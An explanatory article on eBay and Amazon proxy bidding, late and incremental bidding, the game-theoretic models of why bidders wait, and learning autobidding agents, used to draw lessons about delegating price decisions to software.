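# Lessons from proxy bidding for how users delegate price decisions to software

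## How proxy bidding works and what the bidder hands over

In proxy bidding, software bids for a buyer in an online auction, raising the bid by the smallest step needed, up to a maximum the buyer has set. eBay and Amazon both offered it by 1999, and eBay still does. Both sites offered it because most internet auctions ran for several days, often a week. Ockenfels and Roth (2002) point out in *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions* that the market would have stayed small if every bidder had to be online at the same time.

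The software solved that problem and let large numbers of ordinary buyers delegate part of a price decision to a machine. Sellers who let a program reprice their stock now face a similar choice, as do advertisers who let a platform set their bids. So do people who use a shopping agent, meaning AI software that searches for goods and may complete a purchase for a user. Proxy bidding takes over rather little of the buyer's decision, and how far the comparison holds depends on which part it takes over.

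### From a secret maximum to a public price

A bidder on eBay starts by entering a maximum bid, which is a secret limit on how high the software may bid. The bidder can raise it later but generally cannot lower it. The software compares all the bidders' maximums and sets the displayed price one bid increment above the second-highest, but never above the highest. The bid increment, the smallest step by which the price may rise, grows with the price on eBay. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (Kocher and Arun, 2026), a paper by two eBay employees, gives the increment as $0.50 for prices from $5 to $25, $1 from there to $100, and $2.50 from there to $250.

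Suppose a seller lists a camera at an opening price of $30, with a fixed bid increment of $1. Ana enters a maximum of $60. Nobody else has bid, so she leads at $30, and other users cannot see her maximum. Then Ben enters a maximum of $85. The software bids for Ana up to $60, then puts Ben ahead at $61. When Carol enters a maximum of $100, the software bids for Ben up to $85, then puts Carol ahead at $86. No one else bids, so Carol wins and pays $86, which is $14 less than her maximum.

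Suppose Carol gets nervous the night before the close and raises her maximum from $100 to $120. She still pays $86, because Ben's maximum sets the price. The extra $20 would matter only if a rival arrived with a maximum of about $100 or more. For instance, a fourth bidder with a maximum of $110 would beat Carol's original $100 and pay $101. With her maximum at $120, Carol would win instead and pay $111.

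The highest maximum wins regardless of the order in which bids arrive, except that a tie goes to the earlier bidder. Ockenfels and Roth describe the eBay auction of esnipe.com, a sniping service (third-party software that holds a buyer's maximum and submits it in the last seconds). The auction closed on 1 December 2000 at $35,877.77. The last bid arrived ten seconds after the winning one and lost because its maximum was lower. The increment at that price level was $100, so the runner-up must have entered a maximum of $35,777.77. The bid history does not show the winner's maximum.

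Near misses need a little more care. Go back to the moment when Ben leads at $61 with a hidden maximum of $85. Under the rule that Kocher and Arun set out, the next bidder could move the price in four ways:

| New bidder's maximum | Leader afterwards | Displayed price |
|---|---|---|
| $70.00 | Ben | $71.00 |
| $84.50 | Ben | $85.00 |
| $85.50 | New bidder | $85.50 |
| $100.00 | New bidder | $86.00 |

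In every row, the price is the smaller of H and S + d, where H is the highest maximum, S the second-highest and d the increment. With new maxima of $84.50 and $85.50, the top two maxima are less than one increment apart, so the price equals the leader's maximum.

Sellers can also influence the price. Some set a hidden reserve price, below which the item does not sell. A reserve of $90 on the camera would raise Carol's price from $86 to $90. In shill bidding, a dishonest seller, or someone acting for the seller, places bids to push the price up. A shill who entered $95 would add $10 to the $86 Carol would otherwise pay, and she could not tell from the displayed price that the rival was fake.

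### Why a bidder should state the true value

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays about the second-highest bid. The theory is simplest when bids are sealed, so that each bidder submits one bid and learns nothing about the others until the end. William Vickrey published the first theoretical analysis of this sealed version in 1961, and economists often call it a Vickrey auction.

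In an example from Ockenfels and Roth, an antique coin is worth exactly $100 to a bidder. Her bid affects only whether she wins, because the price she pays is based on the highest rival bid. If she bids $100, she wins whenever the highest rival bid is below $100, and she gains the difference between $100 and the price.

If a coin is worth $100 to a bidder, bidding $80 instead of $100 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100. If that rival bids $90, she loses a coin she could have bought for $10 less than it is worth to her. Bidding $120 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120. If that rival bids $110, she wins but pays $10 more than the coin is worth to her. In every other case, the outcome is the same as if she had bid $100. Bidding her true value therefore never does worse than any other bid, whatever her rivals do, which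 economists call a dominant strategy.

A simple bidding tool for a sealed second-price auction therefore needs only one number from the bidder, what the item is worth to her. She doesn't have to guess what others will bid. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, she would gain nothing by winning with a bid of the full $100, so she would have to guess how far below $100 she could safely bid.

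eBay built its advice to bidders on this reasoning. A 1999 help page, which Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, quote at length, recommended "bidding the absolute maximum that one is willing to pay", and doing so early. The context is telling, since eBay was explaining there why it would not accept complaints about last-second bids. Someone who had entered a full maximum and lost had no real grievance, on eBay's account, because another person had simply been willing to pay more. Had the loser bid that way from the start, "the outcome would not be based on time".

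Sellers gave the same advice because a late bid that fails to get through can cost them money. One seller, Axis Mundi, warned buyers that almost every auction brought e-mails from people who had been trying to bid when it closed.

But eBay's auctions are not sealed. The price is visible for days, and anyone can bid again. Ockenfels and Roth argue that under those conditions, bidding one's true value early is not always best. Many bidders did not follow the advice anyway.

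### Values, closing rules and habits of bidding

The sealed-bid argument assumes that the bidder already knows what the item is worth to her, and that other bidders' information would not change it. Economists call this a private value. Someone who wants a particular monitor for home, and can look up its shop price, is close to this case. When an item has a common value, its worth is partly the same for all bidders, but they estimate it from different information, so one bidder can learn from another's bid.

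Ockenfels and Roth illustrate the second kind with a coin that may be genuine or worthless. A dealer can tell which, and would pay $100 for a genuine one. A second bidder can't tell, but would pay $110 if the coin were genuine. A bid from the dealer would give the second bidder evidence that it is. On the first day of the auction, the second bidder can therefore only guess at an "absolute maximum", and a later bid could change that guess. Most items on an auction site probably fall somewhere between the monitor and the coin. To compare the two situations in real auctions, Roth and Ockenfels chose computers, which were mostly new and had retail prices that were easy to find, and antiques, whose value sometimes takes an expert to judge.

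The argument also assumes that rivals cannot respond to a bid, which depends on the closing rule. Under a hard close, long the standard on eBay, the auction ends at a fixed time. Under a soft close, a late bid extends the auction. Amazon's former auction site used a soft close and kept an auction open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. If one bid came in a minute before the scheduled end and another eight minutes later, the auction ran 17 minutes over. Both rules use the same price formula, but they differ in whether a bidder who has just lost the lead has time to respond.

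In 2026 eBay still uses proxy bidding but has begun to give up the hard close. The trade journalist Liz Morton reported in *Say Goodbye To Sniping?* that from 17 August a bid in the final minute of any auction on eBay Australia would reset the clock to 60 seconds. Steiner (2026) reported in *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?* that eBay's US help page still described a test in some categories on 21 August. On 3 September, Morton (2026) reported in *eBay September 2026 Seller News* that eBay had recently extended the rule to more categories across all its marketplaces.

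Two bidding habits go against eBay's old advice. Late bidding, or sniping, means bidding so close to the end that rivals have little or no time to respond. Incremental bidding means starting below one's true limit and raising the maximum each time somebody else takes the lead. Raising a maximum already given to the software is a revision. Incremental bidders who return make revisions, but so do buyers who enter their true limit and later decide to pay more, and the two kinds of bidder can look alike in a bid record.

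Be Connected's *How to bid at an eBay auction*, an Australian government guide, mentions that buyers can still try small bids one by one under the proxy system, as in a regular auction. Suppose Ben had done this with the camera. He enters $40, and the price goes to $41 with Ana still ahead. He enters $50, and it goes to $51. He enters $61 and takes the lead at $61, the same price that a single entry of $85 would have produced. But the software can't bid above $61 for him, so as soon as anyone goes past that, he has to come back and decide again.

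### Four parts of a price decision

Buying something at auction involves at least four separate jobs:

1. judging what the item is worth
2. setting a limit
3. choosing when to bid
4. placing each bid

Proxy bidding takes over only the last step, choosing the amount of each bid. In the camera auction, the software worked out that $86 was enough to put Carol ahead, and it would have kept responding to rival bids while she slept. She did everything before that herself. eBay's software did not estimate what the camera was worth, and it started bidding when she pressed the button.

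The first two jobs are separate, though they are easy to confuse. Be Connected reminds buyers that delivery usually comes on top of the price, so if a camera is worth $100 to Carol and postage is $12, her limit should be $88. If she has seen the same model elsewhere for $80 including postage, her limit should be lower still, even though the camera is worth just as much to her.

People who talk about delegating a price to software may therefore mean quite different amounts of the four. The buyer who enters a full maximum on the first day and never looks again has delegated all of the bidding for the whole auction. Ben, with his $40, $50 and $61, has delegated almost none of it, on the same website and with the same software. A sniping service also carries out the user's choice of timing. As Ockenfels and Roth describe these services, the user sets the maximum early and chooses how many minutes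 or seconds before the end the service should submit the bid. The user may still be able to change these settings later. An advertisement for one such program, BidMaster 2000, promised buyers "complete control", including the freedom to edit the time and the amount during the week.

Other tools take on jobs earlier in the list. A program that recommends a selling price does the second job, and sometimes the first. Its user's main power is the override, which means rejecting or changing a price that software has set or recommended. A shopping agent allowed to act freely could do all four jobs. Proxy bidding has no close equivalent of the override, because the software never proposes a limit for the buyer to reject. The nearest equivalent is revision, in which buyers change a limit they set themselves. This difference matters when comparing eBay bidders with users of newer tools.

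Be Connected's *eBay auction vs Buy It Now?* explains that eBay makes the bids for everyone in the auction. Because nobody opts in to proxy bidding, the number of users is very weak evidence of willingness to delegate. How bidders use the maximum is better evidence, including whether they enter it early and whether they then leave it alone.

Besides handing over the bidding, the buyer tells the platform their maximum, which is secret from other users but has some commercial value to the platform. Some sellers pay eBay a share of the final price for a more prominent place in search results. Kocher and Arun show that, other things equal, when the current leader's hidden maximum is higher, a further bid can be expected to raise the price more, so eBay stands to earn more from showing the listing to one more person. The ranking system they put into use leaves out the hidden maximum. One reason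 they give is that a score based on it could, in theory, subtly reveal what the bidder had entered.

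## Theory: why an informed bidder may wait or come back

In an auction with a hard close, rivals can react to a bid for days, until the last few seconds leave them no time to respond. Ockenfels and Roth (2006) modeled this change in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* and asked when an informed bidder would do well to ignore eBay's advice to enter a full maximum early.

### A last moment that nobody can answer

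The auction in the model runs from time 0 to time 1. Any bid made before time 1 arrives, and the other bidders see its effect on the price while they still have time to respond. At time 1, everyone knows the earlier bidding and can make one more bid without seeing the others' final bids. Each of these final bids arrives with probability p < 1. The price follows eBay's formula, with an opening bid m and a fixed increment s.

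Ockenfels and Roth acknowledge that shrinking the last minute to a single instant is a simplification. But late bids did risk missing the close. In 2000 the sniping service esnipe.com admitted that it could not make sure all its bids reached eBay in time.

Suppose Dana knows that a radio is worth $100 to her. The opening bid is $10, the increment is $1, and nine in ten last-moment bids get through, so p = 0.9. Although she would have a dominant strategy in a sealed second-price auction, she has none here. Ockenfels and Roth prove this by considering only two possible rivals.

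One possible rival, Evan, opens at $10 and does nothing more while he leads, but enters $150 as soon as someone outbids him. Any early bid by Dana therefore loses to him. Her best reply is to enter $100 at the last moment, when she will win at $11 if her bid arrives. With a 90% chance of arrival, she expects to gain 0.9 × $89 = $80.10. The other possible rival, Fay, never bids. Against Fay, Dana does better to bid early, which gains her $90 for certain, than to wait, which gains her an expected 0.9 × $90 = $81.

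The argument has a small gap, because Dana could check on the second day whether anyone had opened the bidding, and then decide. This check doesn't help her if Evan instead stays silent until somebody else bids, and only then enters $150, because he and Fay look the same until Dana acts. Waiting now gives her $81 against either of them, while an early bid gives her $90 against Fay and nothing against Evan. She should therefore bid early only if she is more than 90% sure that her rival is Fay.

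Even at the last instant, $100 is not always her best bid. If the only other maximum is $60, she pays $61 by entering $100 and would have saved 99 cents by entering $60.01. But she would have to guess the rival's maximum almost to the cent, and the saving can never exceed one increment. For practical purposes, the old advice is still right about how much to bid and wrong only about when.

### Replying to an incremental bidder

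Evan's $150 was chosen to make a proof work. A more typical rival bids incrementally, opening at $10 with a true limit of $110. If Dana enters $100 early, he keeps raising his bid until he passes hers, and she earns nothing. If she waits, the software still has only his $10 bid when the auction closes, and she again expects 0.9 × $89 = $80.10.

She profits only because he has not yet told the software the most he is willing to pay. If he had entered $110 on the first day, she would have lost no matter when she bid. Late bidding therefore does little against people who use proxy bidding as eBay intended, but it works very well against people who don't.

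Waiting can earn Dana more even when she would win an open contest. Suppose the incremental bidder's limit is only $60. If she bids $100 early, she wins at $61 and is certain to earn $39, which is less than half of what she expects from waiting. Ockenfels and Roth leave this case open because the better choice depends on the values, the opening bid and p. With these numbers, she should bid early only if his limit is below about $19 or, if his limit is $60, only if more than 56% of last-moment bids fail.

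A soft close removes the gain, because the incremental bidder has time to come back. If his limit is $110, he retakes the lead and Dana gains nothing by waiting. If his limit is $60, he stops there and she pays $61, as she would have if she had bid early, but a late bid might fail. In that case waiting is worth 0.9 × $39 = $35.10 to her, against $39 for bidding early. She still has no dominant strategy under a soft close, because she can't tell what an early bid will provoke, but she can no longer prevent a response by bidding at the very end.

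### Two bidders who both wait

Ockenfels and Roth show that late bidding can be more than a reply to unskilled rivals, so it need not fade as those rivals learn. Suppose Dana and Gus each value the radio at $100, and both know this. If both enter $100 early, the price goes to $100 and the winner gains nothing. Now suppose each plans to wait until the last moment to enter $100, but to enter it immediately if the other bids earlier.

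The chance that both bids arrive is 81%, and then the price is $100 and neither gains. Dana's bid alone arrives 9% of the time, in which case she pays the opening $10 and gains $90. Gus has the same 9% chance. In the remaining 1% of cases neither bid arrives and the radio goes unsold. Each bidder therefore expects

p(1 − p)(100 − 10) = 0.9 × 0.1 × $90 = $8.10.

The seller's expected revenue falls from $100 to 0.81 × $100 + 0.18 × $10 = $82.80. The bidders gain $16.20 of the missing $17.20, and the other dollar is the expected value lost when nobody gets the radio.

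Waiting is an equilibrium for the two bidders, meaning that neither can do better by changing plans alone. If one moved first, the other would respond by bidding $100 and the gain would disappear. Both bidding $100 early is also an equilibrium, so the theorem proves only that mutual waiting can happen.

It also depends entirely on lost bids. Each bidder would expect $22.50 with p at 0.5, 89 cents with p at 0.99, and nothing with perfectly reliable bidding. Wang (2006) raises two strong objections in *Is Last Minute Bidding Bad?*. He finds it hard to believe that large numbers of strangers could coordinate this way, and he points out that eBay had a strong incentive to make late bids reliable because its fees fall with sale prices. Wang also shows that for a single item, with known private values and no lost bids, the only equilibrium is for everyone to enter their full value at the start.

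A soft close breaks the arrangement. Neither bidder will go above $100, and each new maximum must be higher than the last, so the extensions must eventually end. In the last possible extension, both would bid $100 while bids are still certain to arrive, and neither would gain. Since every extension leads to this outcome, neither bidder has a reason to trigger one with a bid that might not arrive, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the start of the auction. The proof needs the mild assumption that a bidder would rather win at full value than lose. Ockenfels and Roth caution that other reasonable assumptions could give somewhat different results.

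Wang's own explanation for late bidding relies on a later auction for an identical item and doesn't assume that any bids are lost. Suppose two identical radios are sold one after the other to three bidders who each want one, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. In the second auction, the two remaining bidders enter their full values. In the first, nobody should pay more than they expect the second radio to cost. For someone who values a radio at $80, that limit is $40, because in a close race for the first radio, the third bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere below $80, and that value would set the price of the second radio.

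Suppose she now sees a rival bid $40 early. She learns that this rival values a radio at $40 or more, so she expects the second radio to cost more too, and her limit for the first rises to $46.67. Because bidding early makes the first radio more expensive, everyone does better by waiting until the last moment in the first auction and bidding at once in the second. On a site that repeatedly lists the same goods, this seems a more natural reason to wait than the hope that someone else's bid will fail to go through.

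### The expert and the amateur

A bidder may also wait to keep a secret. In the previous section's example, a genuine antique coin was worth $100 to a dealer and $110 to an amateur who could not tell whether it was genuine, and a fake was worth nothing to either. Here we add an opening bid of $10 and keep p at 0.9.

If the dealer bids early, the amateur can conclude that the coin is genuine, because a dealer would not pay for a fake. She then bids $110 and wins. If the dealer waits until the last moment, she learns nothing in time, and he gets a genuine coin for $10 if his bid arrives. That chance is worth 0.9 × $90 = $81 to him.

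The plan works only if the amateur stays out, since she could always gamble on the coin without his guidance. Ockenfels and Roth give this condition for her to stay out, where H is what a genuine coin is worth to her:

P(fake) / P(genuine) > (1 − p)(H − m) / m

The right-hand side is her expected gain from bidding on a genuine coin, which she can buy at the opening price only if the dealer's bid fails, divided by her loss from buying a fake. Here it is 0.1 × $100 / $10 = 1, so she stays out if the coin is more likely fake than genuine.

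That threshold is a little too low for this example. If the amateur entered $110, she would win a genuine coin even when the dealer's $100 bid arrived, and would gain $9 at a price of $101. Counting those cases raises the ratio from 1 to 1.81, or about a 64% chance that the coin is fake. The theorem still holds because it requires only that fakes be common enough.

Unlike Dana and Gus, the dealer has a reason to wait even if every late bid goes through, because he can't win by bidding early. This depends on the amateur recognizing his account, since an early bid from an unknown account would tell the amateur much less. The dealer could open a second account, but he would have to build its reputation from nothing.

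Under a soft close, the amateur always has time to respond to the expert's bid. In the model, the expert never wins such an auction, because the amateur can infer from any bid he makes that the coin is worth having. The rule that protects incremental bidders from snipers therefore also prevents an expert from profiting from what he knows.

### Bidders who do not yet know their own value

All the bidders so far could say what they would pay, at least once somebody had told them whether the coin was genuine. Rasmusen (2006), in *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, starts from a colleague who could not. Jeff had entered $2,100 for a custom-made amplifier, and the best rival maximum was $1,400. Five minutes before the close the price began to climb, and it soon stood at $2,150. Only then did he think hard about the amplifier and realize that he would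 have paid $2,500. By that time the auction was over. (Rasmusen admits to some artistic license with the details.)

In Rasmusen's model, working out one's own value takes time and effort, and a sensible bidder puts it off until it might matter. Rasmusen (2002), in slides with the same title, gives numbers. Ivy is bidding for a lamp that could be worth anything from $0 to $100 to her, with every value equally likely, so her best guess is $50. For $5 worth of effort and five minutes of her time she can find out exactly. Her one rival, Jon, knows his own value, which is either $10 or $60 with equal chance. Ignoring increments, her options compare as follows:

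| Ivy's plan | Her expected gain |
|---|---|
| Enter $50 and never investigate | $20.00 |
| Investigate first, then enter the exact value | $19.25 |
| Enter $11 and investigate only if the price gets there | $21.50 |

Starting at $11 is the best plan in the table because half the time Jon drops out at $10, and Ivy gets a lamp worth $50 to her on average for $10 without having to work out its exact value to her. If the price reaches $11, she knows that Jon's value is $60, and she spends the $5 to find out what the lamp is worth to her. There is a 40% chance that it is worth more than $60, in which case she raises her maximum and wins. Her bids would then look the same in a bid record as those of someone who ignored eBay's advice and got carried away.

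Under the plan, she also raises her maximum to $50 before the end if the price never reaches $11, so that Jon can't take the lamp for $11 with a late bid. Jon gains $14.70 on average, compared with the $5 he would gain if she simply entered $50, because she often drops out after investigating. The seller's expected price falls from $30 to $20.30.

Now suppose Ivy follows the advice, enters $50 on the first day and assumes she has no serious rival. If Jon's value is $60 and he bids early, she will notice and investigate what the lamp is worth to her. She will then outbid him 40% of the time, so his expected gain is $6. If he waits until fewer than five minutes remain, she has no time to investigate, so he wins at $50 and gains $10 for certain. Jon therefore has a reason to snipe even if every late bid gets through.

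In Rasmusen's full model, within the range of costs where Ivy would wait to see the price before investigating, rivals with values below a cutoff bid early, hoping that she will investigate and drop out. Rivals above the cutoff wait, but also place a low early bid so that their silence doesn't give them away. A soft close makes waiting useless, but only if the extension is longer than the five minutes Ivy needs to think. Amazon's ten-minute extension would have been long enough. The 60-second reset that eBay introduced in 2026 gives an incremental bidder time to click again, but is too short for Ivy.

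*Learning by bidding* (Hossain, 2008) models an uninformed bidder who learns about her value without paying for information. She cannot name her limit in advance, but on seeing a price she knows whether she would pay more. In what is essentially the only equilibrium, she bids in every period until she leads or the price passes her value. An informed rival bids in the first period if her value is below some cutoff, and otherwise only in the last. The uninformed bidder's small raises look just like naive incremental bidding, but she is using the price to discover the limit she was supposed to enter on the first day.

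### What the increment does to latecomers

*The Effects of Proxy Bidding and Minimum Bid Increments within eBay Auctions* (Rogers, David and colleagues, 2007) identifies a risk of waiting that is unrelated to slow connections. eBay accepts a new maximum only if it exceeds the displayed price by at least one increment. In the paper's example, the increment is $0.25, two bidders have entered maximums of $3.50 and $3.40, and the price stands at $3.50. A third bidder then tries to enter $3.60, but eBay rejects the bid because the minimum is now $3.75. If the auction closed at that point, the item would go to someone who valued it less.

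This danger is smaller the earlier a bidder enters a full maximum, and Rogers and colleagues conclude that people with private values who all use the proxy as intended should bid as soon as they find the auction. They accept that sniping works against incremental bidders and when items have a common value. As a compromise, they suggest that bidders "snipe before the snipers" by bidding too late for an incremental bidder to respond but before the other late bids, which could push the price out of reach.

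Increments also affect what sellers earn from delegation. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, no opening bid and tiny increments, the expected price is $33.33. Rogers and colleagues find that if both bidders enter their full values into the proxy system, revenue peaks at an increment of $25, where the expected price is $44.79. If they instead raise the price by hand in steps of $25, the researchers' formula gives $31.25. The increment helps the seller only because the software adds it on top of the loser's maximum. eBay's increments are much smaller relative to the price, so buyers who delegate there pay a much smaller premium.

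For anyone who studies bid records, the more important result is that they understate how many people wanted an item. If N bidders arrive in random order and each tries to enter one maximum, the expected number of bids on record is only about 2 ln N. With 40 would-be bidders, fewer than eight on average get a bid accepted, and larger increments reduce the number further. Late bidders are especially likely to be missing, so a bid history can also omit unsuccessful snipes.

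### Which predictions data can separate

Several of these explanations lead to the same sight, a bid in the last few seconds. They differ in what should happen when the rules change:

| Reason for bidding late | If late bids never fail | Under a long soft close |
|---|---|---|
| A rival bids incrementally | Continues | Disappears |
| Each bidder hopes the other's bid will fail | Disappears | Disappears |
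| An expert is hiding what he knows | Continues | Disappears |
| A rival might work out her own value | Continues | Disappears |
| Habit or procrastination | Continues | Continues |

Comparing eBay with Amazon can therefore separate strategy from habit. More late bidding on eBay would be evidence of strategy, but wouldn't identify which one. To isolate mutual waiting, a researcher has to make late bids perfectly reliable and see whether people still wait, which is much easier in a laboratory than on eBay. If the expert's motive matters, late bidding should be more common for antiques than for computers under a hard close, with no such gap under a soft one. If Wang's explanation is right, bidders should wait in the earlier of two identical auctions and bid early in the final one.

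Late bidding alone is weak evidence of whether values are private or common, since Ockenfels and Roth find equilibria with late bids in both settings. Wang adds that when similar items sell repeatedly, a bidder's limit in the earlier auction depends on what others are willing to pay, even if her own value is entirely private. An economist who tests for common values by checking whether bidders respond to one another could therefore find them where none exist.

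Revisions are harder to interpret. A naive incremental bidder, an uninformed bidder in Hossain's model and an amateur following a dealer all raise their maximums after losing the lead. The size of the raises helps a little to distinguish bidders, since Ivy makes one jump once she has investigated and the incremental bidder takes many small steps, but Hossain's bidder also returns repeatedly. A raise by someone who is already winning is better evidence, because an incremental bidder has no reason to make one, whereas Ivy plans one shortly before the close. It would also help to know what the bidder believed at the time, but a bid record does not contain that.

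### When the software learns what to bid

eBay's software bids by a fixed rule, and every strategic choice in these models belongs to a person. Advertisers who compete for space on web pages often hand over more. They enter what a click is worth to them, and an agent chooses the bids in a long run of auctions, learning from the results. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, asked whether such users should tell their own agents the truth.

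Their setting is narrow. The same agents bid repeatedly in auctions for the same kind of item, and each user's value per item stays fixed, however many items the user has won. Bids move in small steps such as one cent, and no agent may bid above the value its user reported. The main theorems concern two agents that both minimize regret, the gap between what an agent has earned and what the best single fixed bid would have earned over the same auctions. Averaged over many auctions, that gap shrinks toward zero. In the main example, the agents use multiplicative weights, a method in which each agent keeps a weight for every possible bid, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights.

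Suppose two users report values of $1.00 and $0.50, and the auctions are second-price. At first the agents' bids are scattered. The high-value agent soon learns that any bid above 50 cents wins, and it rarely bids lower after that. The low-value agent then loses no matter what it bids. Since every bid earns it zero, it never learns to favor one over another, and its bids stay spread between 0 and 50 cents. Those losing bids set the price, so in the simulation by Kolumbus and Nisan the winner paid about 27 cents on average, although the textbook price is 50 cents.

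This gives users a reason to lie. A user whose true value is 40 cents loses every auction to a rival who reports 50 if she reports honestly. If she tells her agent $1.00, it wins nearly every time at an average of about 27 cents, and she gains roughly 13 cents per auction. In a simulation of 50,000 auctions, her gain kept growing as she exaggerated further. But the price she pays depends on the range the losing agent bids over, so exaggerating stops being profitable once the rival's report reaches a level somewhat below twice her true value, or somewhere under 80 cents in this example.

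The result reverses in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. A learning agent can work out for its user how far below her value to bid. Kolumbus and Nisan study agents that rarely choose bids with a clearly worse average record. They prove that if the pattern of bids settles down, the user with the higher reported value wins almost always and pays about the other user's value. For the users, this works like a second-price auction, so they gain nothing in the long run by misreporting their values. The proof requires bidding to settle down, but Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from their simulations that the result holds without this condition when agents use multiplicative weights.

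Honest reporting is again not the users' best strategy in a first-price auction for two advertising slots of different quality. When both users report strategically, they keep 89% of the total value and the auctioneer gets 11%. When both are honest, the auctioneer gets 31%. The best report to an agent can also depend on its training schedule, which its user may never see. In earlier work by other researchers, agents that began with a long phase of purely random bidding did reach the textbook outcome in second-price auctions.

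*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) later extended the second-price finding to deterministic truthful auctions in general, and showed that the ratio of the two agents' learning rates can affect whether the losing agent ends up bidding truthfully. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extended the first-price convergence result to auctions with a reserve price and to agents that differ in how heavily they weigh payments. In a companion paper on other kinds of games, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan found that users generally have reasons to misreport to their own agents.

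The size of this effect in real advertising markets is uncertain. Kolumbus and Nisan expect sellers to lose less where many advertisers compete and their values vary from one auction to the next, though they doubt that anyone can assume the loss is small. The advice to exaggerate does not apply to eBay, where the proxy does not learn from one sale to the next and the losing maximum fully determines the price.

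## Bid records: how many bidders bid once, revise or wait

Until October 2000, eBay's public bid histories showed only each bidder's last bid in an auction. Then eBay began to list every accepted bid, so outsiders could count how often bidders raised their maximum. Ockenfels and Roth collected the histories of 308 auctions that closed that month, picked at random from the computers and antiques categories. The histories contain 2,535 bids by 1,339 bidders.

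### One bid or several

In this sample, 62% of bidders bid once and 38% revised their bids. Bidders placed 1.89 bids on average, but those who revised placed a little over three each, which made up about two-thirds of all bids.

Revisers tended to be less experienced. Ockenfels and Roth measured experience by a user's eBay feedback number, which is the number of positive ratings from trading partners minus the number of negative ones. It averaged 61 among revisers and 92 among people who bid once. This measure is rough because it counts sales as well as purchases, many traders never leave a rating, and somebody who has lost fifty auctions and won none can still have a score of zero.

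People also revised more when their rivals did. With experience and the number of bidders held constant, each rival who bid at least twice instead of once was associated with about 0.35 more bids per person. Ockenfels and Roth take this as a sign that incremental bidders draw one another into bidding wars. That is plausible, but an unusually attractive item would also make everybody bid more often, even if they weren't reacting to each other. Together, the factors in the analysis explain only 7% of the variation in how often people bid.

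Some bidders revised their bids after the software immediately outbid them on behalf of someone with a higher hidden maximum. Others revised after losing the lead to a newly entered bid. Those outbid by the software tended to finish bidding earlier in the auction, probably because competing with another person takes longer.

People who raised their maximum while already in the lead had about the same average feedback as people who bid once. Only revisions that pushed up the price were associated with inexperience. A leading bidder might raise their maximum because they had just worked out what the item was worth to them, as Ivy had, or because they were nervous, as Carol was on the night before the camera auction closed.

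### What a single bid can mean

The 62% of bidders who bid once may not all have delegated fully, by entering their true limit early and leaving the bidding to the software. In the camera auction, Ana and Ben each bid once and stayed away after losing the lead, either because they stuck to a limit or because they forgot about the auction. Carol was the only one to raise her maximum, although she had never been outbid. If she hadn't raised it, all three would have counted as single bidders, but her single bid would have been weaker evidence of full delegation than theirs, because nothing had happened to make her reconsider.

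A single bid can also be a snipe. In the October 2000 sample, 12% of the people who bid once did so in the last ten minutes, which left the software little time to bid for them. Without them, the share who bid once falls from 62% to about 55% of all bidders. That is an upper limit on full delegation in this sample, since it still includes people who were never outbid, people who bought the item elsewhere, and people who made one hopeful low bid and moved on.

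Late bids are not a reliable sign of sniping either. The 16% of revisers who placed their last bid in the final ten minutes made up nearly half of all late bidders, and many of them had probably come back to check whether they were still winning. Late bidders who had bid only once did tend to bid closer to the end.

Bid histories also don't show when bidders wish they had bid less. Bidders can raise a maximum but generally can't lower it, so one who regrets entering $100 looks the same in the record as one who is happy with it. eBay allows retractions only on narrow grounds. *Building High-Quality Auction Fraud Dataset* (Elshaar and Sadaoui, 2019) lists a mistyped amount, a changed description and a seller who can't be reached.

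This one-way rule can be a reason to wait. Lim and Shemesh (2019), in *Good Bids Come to Those Who Wait*, imagine someone who wants a bike within a week and would pay up to $100. The only suitable auction she sees closes in three days. If sellers list more bikes before then, she will want to bid well under $100 on this one, because she can try again if she loses. Otherwise, she will want to bid the full $100. If she bids early, she could be stuck with a limit that has become too high, while waiting has no downside as long as she doesn't mind watching the auction. Her reason for waiting doesn't depend on naive rivals, hidden expertise or lost bids.

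A bidder who does enter early can protect herself by starting low. The economists Hopenhayn and Saeedi modeled auctions in which people can raise their bids later, and found that this option leads them to bid less at first than the item is worth to them. In their model, bidders plan for revisions from the start, so a revision need not mean that a bidder lost her nerve or misunderstood the software.

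Buyers can also raise their limits from one auction to the next, which a count of bids per auction misses. Wojciechowska and Waterson (2024), in *Individual bidder behaviour in repeated auctions*, followed people bidding for the iPhone 4 on eBay's UK site in the summer of 2010, when Apple had released too few to meet demand. Buyers who lost one or more auctions before winning a phone generally bid more in successive auctions. A buyer who bid once in each of three auctions, at £520, £550 and then £580, would appear in the records as making three single bids and no revisions. The finding covers only eventual winners, and raising a bid makes winning more likely, so it may exaggerate how common the habit was among all bidders.

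A fairer measure of delegation would be the share who bid again among bidders who lost the lead with plenty of time to respond. The bid histories that eBay published from October 2000 contain the times needed to calculate this share, but Ockenfels and Roth do not report it. Even this measure would be uncertain, because a bidder who doesn't return may not have noticed that she was outbid.

### Late bidding on eBay and Amazon

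Bid records are clearer evidence of timing than of delegation, because two large sites ran similar auctions with different closing rules. Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on eBay with 240 on Amazon, all completed between October 1999 and January 2000. Half the auctions on each site were for computers and half for antiques. Each auction had at least two bidders, and 2,279 bidders took part overall. These records predate the change in eBay's bid histories, so they show when each person last bid but not how often.

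Late bidding is hard to define under Amazon's soft close because the ten-minute rule meant that every bid came at least ten minutes before the actual close. Measured against that close, no bid could count as sniping. Roth and Ockenfels instead timed each bid against a hypothetical deadline, the moment when the auction would have ended if neither that bid nor any later one had arrived.

In the earlier example of an Amazon auction, one bid arrived a minute before the scheduled end and another eight minutes later. The first bid extended the auction to nine minutes past the scheduled end, so the second bidder acted with two minutes left. The auction finally closed 17 minutes late, 18 minutes after the first bid and 10 minutes after the second. The data nevertheless record the bids as one minute and two minutes early, because that is how much time each bidder would have seen on the clock.

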